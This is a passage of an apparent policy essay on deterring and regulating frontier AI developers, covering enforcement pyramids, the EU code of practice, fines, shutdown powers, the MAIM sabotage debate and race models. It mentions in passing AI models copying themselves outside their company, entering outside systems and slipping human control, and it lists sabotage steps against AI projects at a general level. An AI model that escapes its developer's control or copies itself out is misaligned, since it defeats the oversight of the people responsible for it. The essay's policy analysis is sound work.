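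The regulator learns which company is careless and which is evasive from how each responds, so it doesn't need to know in advance. A regulator that only persuades would let C ignore it, while one that punishes at once would antagonise companies willing to cooperate. The regulator also needs the middle levels, because if it can only write a letter or ban a company outright, C may guess that it will never dare to impose the ban. CAISI tests only with a developer's consent, so it has no powers above the base of the pyramid.

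American security regulators already behave much like this. Mitch and colleagues found that most of them reserve punishment for serious, repeated or wilful violations and usually let a company correct its faults first. Their hypothetical AI law would give a developer 90 days to fix a moderate problem and 30 days to fix a critical one, with monthly meetings to check progress. A developer that finished on time would return to good standing without a fine.

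The pyramid fits frontier AI less well because working up from the base takes time, and a developer's first serious breach could be a catastrophe. The starting level should therefore depend on how much harm the breach could do. The regulator should respond to a late form with a conversation, but if a developer can't say whether its model has copied itself outside the company, the regulator should be able to stop the model's use at once and establish the cause afterwards.

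### Letting developers choose their regime

A government can also learn about developers by letting them choose between regimes. Game theorists call this screening, in which the party that lacks information designs the options so that different types of participant will prefer different ones.

Suppose a developer can open its safety records to inspectors and have two inspections a year, or keep its records private and have ten. Each inspection costs the developer $1 million. Opening the records would cost A $2 million because its records are in order, and C $12 million because it would have to fix the problems they reveal. A opens its records because it would pay $4 million in total, rather than $10 million if it kept them private. C keeps its records private because it would pay $14 million to open them, rather than $10 million. The government learns from these choices where to send its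 inspectors.

This works only if the number of inspections is set correctly. If private records led to 20 inspections a year, C would open its records too. The government would then learn nothing from the choice itself, though it would see what C had been hiding. If private records led to only three inspections a year, even A would keep its records private.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI partly works this way. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The AI Act binds every provider, but signing the code changes how a provider proves that it complies with the Act. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported that companies that decline to sign miss out on the legal certainty signatories get.

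The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, and xAI, which signed only the safety and security chapter. Before the first signatories became public, Meta had announced that it would not sign, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that major Chinese developers have not signed either. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains how the Commission treats each group.

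| Choice | Developers | Treatment by the Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the whole code | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI and others | It mainly monitors whether they follow the code and gives them more trust |
| Signed one chapter | xAI | It treats xAI as a signatory on safety, but xAI must prove in other ways that it complies on transparency and copyright |
| Did not sign | Meta, Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek | They must report their own measures and explain how these satisfy the law; they may get more requests for information and for access to their models |

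The code is a fairly weak way to screen developers, because signing it takes little commitment. A company can withdraw at any time, and the European Commission promised to treat early signatories that had not yet done everything in the code as acting in good faith. Signing also brings fewer questions from the Commission, which appeals to careful and careless companies alike. The Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed. A signature isn't much evidence that a company can control its models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all signed before their models entered outside systems in 2026, and Meta, which had not signed, had a similar incident.

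A refusal is also hard to interpret. xAI considered the transparency and copyright rules harmful, according to Outlook Business, so its partial signature is no evidence that its safety work is poor. Because the code has separate chapters, the Commission could at least see which part xAI objected to. When a company refuses all three chapters, the Commission can't tell from the refusal alone whether the company objects to safety tests, to copyright rules or to signing anything voluntary.

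### How the EU has used its powers

Before August 2026, the AI Office relied on technical discussions with developers about how they assessed and reduced risks. Since then it has been able to take stronger measures, including restricting a model's access to the EU market, as Stan (2026) describes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

The first requests for information, in late August, treated developers differently according to their conduct. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Commissioner Virkkunen told Euractiv, in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, that some providers got no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them.

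The Commission sent a separate set of requests about copyright to more than 30 companies. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, these companies had not published detailed summaries of their training data or taken part in the AI Office's informal discussions. Arab48 reported that the Commission also wrote to Chinese companies. A request does not mean that the Commission has established a breach.

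A company that ignores a request can get another one, and it can be fined for ignoring the second or for giving false or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can do its own evaluation of the model and then order specific corrections, with a fine for breaking the rules as the last resort.

Sparing cooperative companies also saves work for the EU AI Office, which may be understaffed. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain that judged the office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for general-purpose models by 2030. But the Commission did not say which companies it had spared or what they had done to qualify, so other companies can't tell how to get the same treatment, and outsiders can't check whether the Commission treated similar companies alike.

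### What other industries' security rules show

The RAND study offers some evidence on whether such rules work. It compared security regimes in American industries including nuclear power, chemicals, electricity, health care and payment cards, and included interviews with 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. To work, the regimes needed an authority with enough power and staff, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and penalties or the loss of benefits for companies that didn't comply. Where one of these was weak, fewer companies complied.

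When companies certify their own compliance, required safeguards can be missing. In the early years of American health privacy rules, regulators relied mainly on self-assessment. When they began auditing a sample of organisations, they found that many lacked basic protections for electronic records. The Defense Department also let contractors certify their own cybersecurity. Audits in 2019 found contractors that did not use multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and many contractors now need an independent assessment to win contracts. If a government requires a cheap safeguard of every AI developer but takes each developer's word that it is in place, only some of them may actually have it.

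Independent checks and voluntary rules can also fail. Some of the scanning tools for payment-card security missed known weaknesses, so companies with serious flaws were certified. Until Congress gave the electricity industry's standards body the power to enforce its security rules in 2005, the rules were voluntary and some companies did not fully follow them.

Mitch and colleagues compare four options for frontier AI. They expect mandatory government standards to bring the most security and compliance, but also the heaviest burden on industry. Conditions on federal contracts come next, then industry-run certification, then self-regulation. This ranking is their judgement. They had too little public data on how secure the regulated companies were to say which kind of regime works best, so the study is stronger evidence about why regimes fail than about which one a government should choose.

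### Cheap checks and meaningful penalties

How much checking is enough depends partly on what a check costs. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) explores this with a mathematical model of AI users and developers who meet repeatedly. A developer offers either a safe system, which costs more to build, or an unsafe one. Users decide whether to use the system and how often to pay for a check. The paper defines trust as checking less often. In most of the analysis, both groups tend to copy the strategies that have earned more.

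In one set of simulations, a developer earns 4 in each round in which someone uses its system, minus 0.5 if it makes the system safe or a penalty of 0.1 if it doesn't. If users never check, an unsafe developer earns more than a safe one, 3.9 per round compared with 3.5. If users check every round and leave as soon as they find a problem, the unsafe developer earns 3.9 once and then nothing, an average of 0.39 over ten rounds, while the safe developer still earns 3.5 per round.

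Checks by users can therefore make safety worthwhile for developers even when the penalty is tiny. Without checks, the penalty must exceed the 0.5 cost of safety. But users have a reason to stop checking once developers behave well, because each check costs them something.

The model has three stable long-run outcomes. Users may reject AI while developers stay unsafe, widely use unsafe systems, or widely use safe ones. The third outcome requires a penalty larger than the extra cost of safety, and a checking cost low enough for users to check at least occasionally. In the simulations with the small penalty, developers became safe when the checking cost was very low. When it was 0.5, developers swung between safe and unsafe as users relaxed and then grew wary again. When it was 1, users stopped checking, developers exploited them, and users eventually stopped using the technology. In a version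 where users and developers learned by trial and error, safe development persisted at higher checking costs because some users kept checking.

One of the users' strategies resembles a tier based on conduct. These users check every round until they have seen several safe rounds in a row, then check only some of the time. If they find an unsafe system, they go back to checking every round. With the paper's settings of three safe rounds and a one-in-four chance of a check afterwards, such a user checks a safe developer an average of 4.75 times over ten rounds instead of ten. A regulator could treat A similarly, inspecting it less often as its record improves but never stopping entirely.

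The model can't be used to work out how large a fine should be or how often a government should inspect, because it assumes that users do all the checking, that the regulator only imposes a fixed penalty, and that a check always reveals the truth. It also assumes that customers will leave an unsafe developer, which they may not do if the harm falls on somebody else. A customer who gets good answers from a chatbot may not care that its weights are easy to steal. For dangers like that, government inspectors have to do the checking and the penalty has to provide more of the deterrence.

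### Objections to treating developers differently

Differential treatment lets a government concentrate its inspectors on the developers most likely to cause harm, and it gives every developer a reason to improve its record. It also gives officials discretion, which they can misuse.

Officials might go easy on companies with political friends, or punish companies for their opinions. A government can make this harder by publishing in advance which facts will add or remove extra safeguards for a company, giving written reasons for each decision and letting companies appeal to a court. The Commission's unexplained "close dialogue" with some developers falls short of this standard, even if it had good reasons for sparing them.

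A slower danger is capture, in which a regulator that depends on a company for information, and whose staff may hope to work there, can come to see the company's interests as its own. The lower levels of the pyramid may make this more likely because they consist of friendly conversation. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving public-interest groups the same information as the regulator, a seat in the negotiations and the right to sue. This is difficult in frontier AI because some of the information would help thieves, but a government could give a few outsiders security clearance. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has opened channels for whistleblowers and complaints, which give it some information that companies did not choose to provide.

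The usual argument for treating some developers more strictly is that a company's record is a relevant difference, as it is when an insurer charges a careless driver more. Some critics may still object that the law should treat every company alike. Inspections can also distort the record. Suppose there are two developers, and each inspection of either has a 20 percent chance of finding a fault. If the regulator inspects one ten times and the other twice, it will find on average 2 faults at the first and 0.4 at the second. It may then conclude that it was right to suspect the first, and inspect it even more. To avoid this, the regulator should compare faults per inspection and inspect every developer at random some of the time.

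A foreign developer may also suspect that its tier reflects its nationality. Governments can partly address this with rules that domestic and foreign companies can satisfy in the same way. The EU's code has American and European signatories, but that won't persuade a government that already regards European technology law as an attack on its own companies.

The damage from favouritism, capture or an honest mistake depends on what a good record lets a company do. If a government lets a trusted developer skip a security measure and that trust is misplaced, the developer's model is left unprotected. If the developer must have the same measure as everyone else but is inspected twice a year instead of ten times, inspectors find the problem later. A government should therefore be more willing to relax inspections than security standards for a trusted developer. When a safeguard is too expensive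 to require of everyone, the government has to use developers' records to decide who needs it, and published criteria and a right of appeal matter most in those decisions.

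## Penalties and threats that deter a developer

Safeguards limit the harm a developer can do, but some developers would gain by evading them. To deter those developers, a government must state clearly what they may not do, be able to detect and punish violations, and make them believe that punishment will follow.

### The basic test

As long as companies that comply face no punishment, the formula for fines reduces to a simpler test. A developer will respect the line when

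chance of punishment × penalty > gain from crossing the line.

Suppose a company would gain 4 by skipping a safety test, and the penalty is 10. To deter the company, the chance of punishment has to exceed 40 percent. If it is 30 percent, the company expects to gain 4 and lose 3, so it skips the test. If the government also confiscates the gain, a company that is caught loses 14, and any chance above 29 percent is enough to deter it.

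A breach is punished only if inspectors notice it, the government can prove it, and the government then imposes a penalty. Suppose inspectors notice 70 percent of breaches, the government can prove 80 percent of those, and it penalizes 70 percent of the ones it can prove. The overall chance of punishment is then about 39 percent, which is too low for the threat to work, even though each stage succeeds most of the time. If inspectors noticed 75 percent of breaches instead, the chance would be 42 percent and the threat would work. A vague limit makes breaches harder to prove, because the company can argue that it never crossed it.

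The company acts on its own estimate of the chance of being punished, which may be wrong. If the true chance is 60 percent but the company believes it is 20 percent, it will break the rule and probably be punished. The government could have prevented this breach by making its record of enforcement better known.

Penalties also have a ceiling. The EU's maximum fine of 3 percent of worldwide turnover is €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. Even with a 40 percent chance of being imposed in full, that fine deters only breaches worth less than €240 million to the company, and releasing a leading model a few months early could be worth more. Fines are even less of a deterrent to a company close to bankruptcy, because it can't lose more than it has.

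*Refining MAIM* (2025), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute essay about deterring states, draws a longer list of conditions from military research. One is that nobody can reach the dangerous result without crossing the line. A rule against releasing an untested model fails this condition if the model can do its damage inside the company. Another is that the target responds to incentives. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that an AI system outside human control may not.

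### Which threats reach which developer

The same penalty can deter careful company A but not evasive company C. If the penalty is 10, any chance of punishment above 10 percent deters A, because it would have run most of the test anyway and gains only 1 by skipping the rest. C gains 4 and hides its breaches well enough to keep its chance of punishment at 25 percent. Its expected penalty is 2.5, which is less than its gain, so it goes ahead.

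The government could raise the penalty for C above 16 or punish concealment separately. If hiding a breach adds 10 to the penalty, C expects to lose 5 and complies. Whistleblower protections and surprise inspections would also help, because C's main advantage is that nobody sees what it does.

Company B is careless and seldom breaks a rule on purpose, but the threat of a penalty may still lead its managers to spend more on monitoring. A suspension that lasts until B repairs the fault gives them a more direct reason to do so than a fine does.

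| Developer | Instruments that reach it | Main weakness of the threat |
|---|---|---|
| A, careful | Fines, licences, government contracts | Little, unless the government punishes honest mistakes |
| B, careless | Repair deadlines, suspension until it fixes the fault | B may not know that it is breaking a rule |
| C, evasive | Fines, licences, loss of contracts, extra penalties for concealment | C hides its breaches, so the chance of punishment is low |
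| D, under a rival government | Export controls, diplomacy, threats against the state behind it | Courts cannot collect a fine from it |

Export controls can hurt D, but they deter it only if they depend on what D does. A government that refuses to sell D any advanced chips, and would keep refusing whatever D did, has no sales it can threaten to stop. The refusal might still slow D down, but that is a different aim. To deter D with chips, the government would have to sell it some and be ready to stop.

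### Powers to stop a dangerous system

A government can also threaten to stop a system altogether. CAISI has no power to do so, but Dario Amodei's plan would let regulators block a release. The compulsory tests in several American draft bills would have little effect unless someone could act on the results.

Even that would have missed the year's best-known accidents, because they happened during tests, when there was no release to block. To cover such cases, a shutdown power has to extend to training, testing and internal use. It also has to take effect within hours, with appeals heard afterwards. Many developers rent computers from cloud companies, so a regulator could also send its order to the cloud company.

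A shutdown order can prevent harm even if the threat of it deterred nobody, but the threat of a complete shutdown is often too severe to be believed. Suppose C would lose 100 if the regulator closed all its systems, but thinks the chance of that is only 2 percent because hospitals and government offices use them. Its expected loss is 2, less than the 4 it gains by skipping the test. If the regulator could instead suspend C's next release, C would lose 12. If C thought there was an even chance of that, its expected loss would be 6, enough to deter it from skipping the test. A law should therefore let a regulator stop one training run, one model's access to the internet or one release, and keep complete closure for emergencies.

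### How precise a threat should be

If the United States promised specific sanctions against any state that stole an American model, other states would know what to expect. But if the thief were a state whose help the United States needed at the time, it would have to impose the sanctions anyway or lose credibility. A threat of "serious consequences" would let the United States choose its response, but a state considering theft might expect a light one.

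Gekker and colleagues address this problem in their agenda for AI security, where they aim to deter states from attacking American developers. They propose a detailed, largely classified policy to guide officials, and a short public statement that is deliberately less specific. The policy would set out proportionate responses to different acts, such as stealing model weights, sabotaging a datacentre, tampering with suppliers or coercing a company's staff. These could include economic sanctions and diplomatic measures. No American office is yet in charge of producing such a policy.

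The agenda also warns that a public list of strategic AI assets could show attackers which targets are valuable and poorly defended. It doesn't expect deterrence to stop every attack, and would count fewer or less severe attacks as a success. That standard is reasonable for theft, which a country can survive several times, but less reassuring when a single breach could cause a catastrophe.

A domestic regulator must be more precise, because companies can challenge a penalty in court and need to know what the law forbids. But an exact threshold gives companies a reason to stay just below it. For example, a company could avoid the duties in California's law by training a model with slightly fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Regulators can reduce this problem by combining a numerical threshold with a general duty, such as a duty to keep control of any model that can attack other computers.

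### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A government can't fine a project in a rival country, but it may be able to sabotage it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases a theory of deterrence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), on this possibility. The name comes from mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return. Under MAIM, a state that tries to dominate the others through AI should expect them to disable its project before it succeeds.

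The argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that builds one could lose control of it, which would endanger every other state, or keep control and possibly gain a decisive strategic advantage. Rival states have a reason to stop it in both cases, and Hendrycks and colleagues believe these rivals could do so, because the most advanced projects need huge datacentres that are hard to hide or defend. Burying a datacentre would make construction take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars, and hackers and disloyal employees could still get in.

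The proposed responses form a ladder.

| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading a developer's internal messages, spying on its staff's devices |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing model weights, quietly spoiling a training run, making chips fail more often |
| Open cyberattack | Deleting code, disabling a datacentre or the power plant that supplies it |
| Physical attack | Striking datacentres or their power plants |
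| Wider hostilities | Attacking many datacentres, threatening targets unrelated to AI |

Suppose one state learns through espionage that another is using thousands of AI systems to design their successors. The first state complains privately. If the work continues, it corrupts some of the training data, and after that it shuts down the datacentre's cooling. The other state can back down at each step. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are probably unnecessary.

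They regard mutual vulnerability as the situation that states are already in, but they don't expect it to stay stable by itself. They want states to do the following:

- agree on what each step of the ladder means, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war;
- develop better cyberattacks, so that they have less need for missiles;
- build large datacentres far from cities;
- refrain from fortifying them, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972;
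- keep advanced chips away from reckless regimes and extremists;
- allow inspections that distinguish a dangerous project from a datacentre serving ordinary customers.

AI systems might eventually carry out some inspections and report only whether a site complied, which would protect the site's secrets. States might also build a joint off-switch. Hendrycks and colleagues see the standoff as a way to gain time for such arrangements and don't expect it to last for decades.

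Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list seven features that make nuclear deterrence effective. They find that MAIM lacks four of them: a clear line, a visible attack, an identifiable attacker and a shared understanding of the rules. They consider the other three doubtful under MAIM: that a state could still strike back after an attack, that its strike would succeed, and that it would keep control of its own weapons.

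Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the nuclear comparison was meant mainly to teach the idea. MAD depends on retaliation after an attack, while MAIM depends on stopping a project before it finishes, so a state need not survive a first strike to carry out its threat. This answers some of the seven points. It is still disputed whether states can see the danger, agree on where to draw the line, stop a project and avoid a war.

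### What rivals can observe

To stop a dangerous project, a state has to recognise it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips, computing power and datacentres are unreliable signs of progress, because a better algorithm can make up for a lack of all three. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with a model that needed far less infrastructure than its American competitors. A breakthrough might also come too quickly for spies to report it. Spying could also provoke a crisis, since an agent who can measure a rival's progress can usually steal its methods.

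A state that overlooks a real bid for dominance may lose its independence, but a state that attacks after every alarm could end up attacking mostly harmless projects. Suppose that one of 20 large AI projects is dangerous, and that intelligence agencies flag a dangerous project 90 percent of the time and a harmless one 10 percent of the time. On average they will raise 0.9 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones, so about two out of three alarms will concern a harmless project.

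Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their transparency proposals would improve visibility. They add that, under most projections, rivals would have months or years between the start of fully automated AI research and superintelligence. Their point about the danger is fair, since states would spy on and fear each other even without MAIM. But a state still has to be able to find a project to deter it, whatever the cause of the secrecy.

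MIRI also considers the plan for inspections circular. States are supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage, but without inspections they don't know what to sabotage. They could threaten something else, such as ordinary datacentres, but other states would have good reason to resist that as blackmail.

### Where the line lies

Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with full autonomy and produce ever better successors. MIRI objects that this is about as late as a state could react. It also expects developers to approach the line gradually, which strategists call salami slicing. If AI systems do 30 percent of a company's research this year, 50 percent next year and 70 percent the year after, no single increase looks like a reason for war.

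An earlier line has problems too, because a model that becomes better at ordinary programming will probably become better at AI research as well, even if nobody intended it. Developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and a foreign government knows less than they do. Developers can also improve a model considerably after its main training.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without an exact line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where that threshold lies. Courts likewise enforce laws that use words such as "reasonable". States can discuss what they will tolerate as the technology changes, and a small act of sabotage can show that a project has gone too far. They concede that a threat would not work if it were tied to something as vague as "AGI"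 (artificial general intelligence), which usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks.

Vague words work in law because a judge eventually decides what they mean, and both sides usually accept the judgement. Rival states have no such judge. American power grids may also have survived for reasons unrelated to the generals' statements. Still, the reply shows that critics ask too much if they demand a line as clear as a missile launch. MIRI would draw the line at making advanced chips or concentrating them in datacentres, which foreign governments can observe more easily. But this line would also hold back useful AI.

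### Whether sabotage would work

MIRI distinguishes deterrence by denial, which convinces a state that its project will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which convinces it that it will be worse off even if the project succeeds. The lower steps of the MAIM ladder work mostly by denial, which has to be very reliable when success is worth a lot. Suppose a project costs 5 and success is worth 100. A state that cares only about the average result will start the project unless sabotage has more than a 95 percent chance of stopping it. A cautious government might be deterred by a lower chance, as MIRI acknowledges, but one that fears domination by its rival might accept even worse odds.

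Sabotage may be far less reliable than that. Developers watch their training runs closely and can go back to an earlier saved version after an attack. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the small sample of simulation games that MIRI's essay describes, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed the work but didn't stop it.

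Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) add in *Against racing to AGI* that algorithms and chips will keep improving while the datacentres are under threat, so a developer may eventually not need a giant datacentre to go beyond today's frontier. They conclude that deterrence could slow progress for a while but is unlikely to halt it permanently.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, raise a different problem. A state loses its project whether it gives the project up or continues and suffers sabotage, so it may as well continue and hope that the sabotage fails.

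Hendrycks and Khoja answer that today's developers have lax security and depend on fragile supply chains, which powerful states could block for months or years. They also say that MAIM can be useful without stopping a project. A state that expects sabotage of its riskiest work may choose safer methods or divert money from research to defences. A state that fortifies its project and refuses to negotiate also reveals its intentions.

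That makes MAIM a plausible way to slow a race and steer it away from the riskiest methods. This is a weaker claim than the original, which was that states should assume rivals will disable their projects before completion. The most discreet sabotage also works poorly as a warning. Training runs often go wrong by accident, which helps a saboteur hide, but a developer that blames a software bug has no reason to change its plans.

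### The danger of escalation

A state that sabotages a rival's project may face retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the US government said in a 2018 review of nuclear policy that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war, in which case their threat to sabotage an American project would not be credible. Wildeford and Delaney also describe the opposite strategy, in which the United States hardens its datacentres, hides its progress and promises massive retaliation for any attack. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without firm agreement on red lines and escalation ladders.

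A government can't fully adopt both MAIM and a policy like the one Gekker and colleagues recommend. That policy would have the United States punish states that sabotage its AI projects, while MAIM requires it to leave those projects open to sabotage and accept some attacks as legitimate. As a compromise, it might promise to punish attacks on ordinary AI services and agree with rivals on a narrow category of projects that the promise doesn't cover. That would require a kind of inspection that states don't yet have.

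States could also lose the milder ways of carrying out a threat. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect important projects to become much better protected, partly because AI systems will find and fix weaknesses in their software. If hackers and spies can no longer get in, a state could carry out its threat only with missiles, and it might fire them at a datacentre because it wrongly believed that a dangerous model was inside.

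Hendrycks and Khoja think that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence creates. In their view, a bid for total dominance is the real aggression, and sabotage can be a proportionate defence. A state with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might start a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' work or stealing their models. An agreed escalation ladder would at least give states steps to take before going to war.

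This argument is convincing if the only alternative is an unrestrained race. States could also negotiate limits and enforce them with sanctions, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer because it is less likely to lead to war. They say they can't determine whether deterrence or a race carries the greater nuclear risk, and nobody has evidence that would settle the question.

### Three or more projects

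Most of this debate is about a scenario with one American project and one Chinese project. When there are several developers, sabotaging the leader can put a less careful developer in front.

Suppose A is 12 months from superintelligence, C is 15 months away and D is 20. A has a 5 percent chance of losing control of its system, while C and D each have a 20 percent chance. If D's government sabotages A and delays it by six months, C finishes first. The attack postpones superintelligence by only three months and makes the first system four times as likely to escape control. Because A and C are in the same country, D's government is no safer from foreign domination. To get the full six months, it would also have to delay C by at least three months, which would take a second attack and risk retaliation again.

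If A is the most open developer, it is also the easiest to attack. It publishes its safety policies, reports its accidents and admits outside testers, so foreign agencies know more about it than about C. If openness makes sabotage more likely, A has a reason to disclose less, as C does.

The number of governments also matters. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state should expect sabotage if any rival considers its project an unacceptable risk. If each rival has a 10 percent chance per year of attacking by mistake, five rivals acting independently have a 41 percent chance per year of at least one mistaken attack. Yet when the danger is real, each of the five may wait for another to act and bear the retaliation. The victim may not know which of them attacked it.

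States could reduce the first problem by threatening any project that begins an intelligence recursion, whether or not it is in the lead. C would then face the same threat as A if it began one. But a state would have to watch all the contenders at once, and AI Frontiers counts at least a dozen American organisations developing frontier models. It would also have to be careful about stealing a leader's weights, because theft narrows the gap between rivals but gives a dangerous model to another developer, which may not have the original safeguards.

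### When a shared catastrophe does not deter

A developer may need threats to deter it even if its own system could kill everyone, including its staff. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this danger need not deter anyone. In Tan's model, two rivals race to deploy AGI, and a catastrophe caused by either harms both equally.

Let *V* be the value of winning, *s* the chance that the system is safe, *D* the loss that each side suffers in a catastrophe, and *I* the cost of deploying. In the simplest case, the winner takes the whole prize. A developer that deploys first expects

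*sV* − (1 − *s*)*D* − *I*.

If it waits and its rival deploys, it expects

−(1 − *s*)*D*.

The loss from a catastrophe, *D*, appears in both lines, so it cancels out when the developer compares them. The developer deploys whenever *sV* is greater than *I*, however large *D* is.

Suppose winning is worth 30, deploying costs 10 and the system has an 80 percent chance of being safe.

| Loss from a catastrophe | Deploying first | Waiting while the rival deploys | Both waiting |
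|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | −20 | 0 |
| 400 | −66 | −80 | 0 |

In both rows, the developer expects to lose by deploying, but it deploys anyway because it expects to lose 14 more by waiting. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". When the catastrophe is a loss of 100, the region covers prizes worth between 12.5 and 37.5. When it is a loss of 400, the region extends to 112.5. A worse catastrophe means that developers expect to lose by deploying in more cases, but it doesn't make any of them stop. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a state that holds its fire can expect to survive, so the prospect of a worse war gives it a stronger reason to wait.

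Distrust between developers makes this worse. If A believes its own system has an 80 percent chance of being safe and C's only 60 percent, A expects to lose 40 if C goes first but 20 if A does. A would then deploy even if the prize were worth nothing. Tan calls this extra motive the "saviour premium", and it grows with the size of the catastrophe. A may be right about C, but if C believes the same about A, both will hurry to deploy.

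The cancellation depends on strong assumptions. The rivals must be equally exposed to the catastrophe, the loser must get little or nothing, and in the basic model their systems must be equally safe. Most importantly, a developer that waits must expect its rival to deploy anyway. Tan defends this last assumption by saying that the model describes a race already under way. Tan contrasts it with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which both sides can choose restraint before the race begins. In that model, cooperation can be stable if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first.

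A larger catastrophe does encourage restraint, as long as each developer thinks the other might hold back. Suppose the developer in the example is instead unsure whether its rival will deploy, and nothing happens if both wait. When the catastrophe causes a loss of 100, the developer deploys only if it thinks its rival is more than 30 percent likely to deploy. When the loss is 400, that threshold rises to 82.5 percent.

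Tan expects "warning shots", disasters that don't threaten humanity's survival, to leave the race unchanged because the winner would still take everything. In November 2026, Anthropic decided to postpone training its next model although nothing obliged its competitors to wait, which suggests that real developers don't always behave like those in Tan's model. But delaying training by several weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a decisive lead.

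A government can discourage a company from deploying first by requiring a large deposit before deployment, which the company forfeits if it deploys without independent safety certification. The government or an independent custodian already holds the money, so the company has less reason to doubt that the penalty will be enforced. In the example, going first is worth 14 more than waiting, so losing a deposit of more than 14 would deter the company. Tan's formula gives 70 because it counts the deposit as lost only when the system turns out to be unsafe, but under the rule Tan describes, every company that skips certification forfeits the deposit.

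Tan's formula requires a deposit of twice *D* to make the company as cautious as both sides together would want. Tan accepts that nobody could pay this if *D* were the cost of global ruin. A smaller deposit would still help, particularly against disasters that society could survive. Guaranteeing the loser part of the prize would also reduce the incentive to rush. In the example, a 40 percent share would have the same effect as the full deposit.

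A government can demand such a deposit from A, B and C, but not from D. If D's government requires nothing similar, D can still deploy first at no extra cost, and the other three would have good reason to expect D to do so.

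## Enforcing rules against several developers with limited means

The calculations so far assume that a developer's chance of punishment is fixed. When a government has staff for only a few cases at a time, that chance falls as more developers break the rules, so each developer's decision depends on what it expects the others to do.

### Two stable outcomes

Suppose that companies A, B and C would each gain 4 by skipping a safety test, and that the penalty is 10. The government sees every breach but can punish only one per period. If all three skip the test, the government picks one at random, so each expects to lose 3.3, which is less than the 4 it gains. If only one skips, it is certain to lose 10 and would have done better to comply.

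| How many of the other two skip the test | Expected penalty for skipping it too | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | Comply |
| One | 5 | Comply |
| Both | 3.3 | Skip |

The same law, penalty and staff can therefore produce full compliance or none. Each outcome is an equilibrium, meaning no company gains by changing its behaviour alone. Which one occurs depends on what the companies expect of each other. With *m* punishments per period, a penalty of *F* and a gain of *g*, a company gains by breaking the rule once the number of companies breaking it exceeds *m* × *F* / *g*, which is 2.5 here.

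In *When Brute Force Fails* (2005), the crime policy scholar Mark Kleiman describes the same effect among ordinary offenders. He argues that frequent offences overwhelm the police, and that the resulting low risk of punishment keeps offences frequent.

More staff can lead to fewer punishments. If the government in the example could punish two companies per period, each company would expect to lose 6.7 when all three skipped the test. All three would therefore comply, leaving nobody to punish. Kleiman gives a two-person version in *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy. Complying with a rule costs Al and Bob $10 each, the penalty is $15, and the authority can punish only one of them per round. Both break the rule, and one pays the penalty each time. If the authority can punish both, neither breaks the rule. A legislature that judged a regulator by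 its number of fines might then cut the staff who were making companies comply.

A temporary increase in enforcement capacity can be enough. If the government borrows a second team for a while, all three companies comply. Once each expects the others to keep complying, the threat of one punishment per period will keep all three doing so.

### Announcing an order

The government can also remove the bad outcome without hiring anyone. Suppose it announces that if several companies skip the test, it will punish A before B and B before C. A will now lose 10 if it skips the test, whatever the others do, so it complies. B can predict this and knows it would be next in line, so it complies too. C reasons the same way, and the government imposes no penalty.

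The companies have to know the order in which the government would punish them. If the government kept it secret, each company would still put its chance of punishment at one in three when all three skipped the test, and would still be better off skipping it.

A fourth developer, D, might answer to a rival government that rewards it for skipping the test. If D gains 15 from skipping and is certain to lose 10 to sanctions, it will still skip. If D is first in the order, it uses up the enforcing government's one punishment in every period, so A, B and C face no risk of punishment and skip the test too. If D is last, A, B and C comply for the same reasons as before, which leaves the punishment available for D.

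| Order of punishment | Who skips the test | Whom the government punishes |
|---|---|---|
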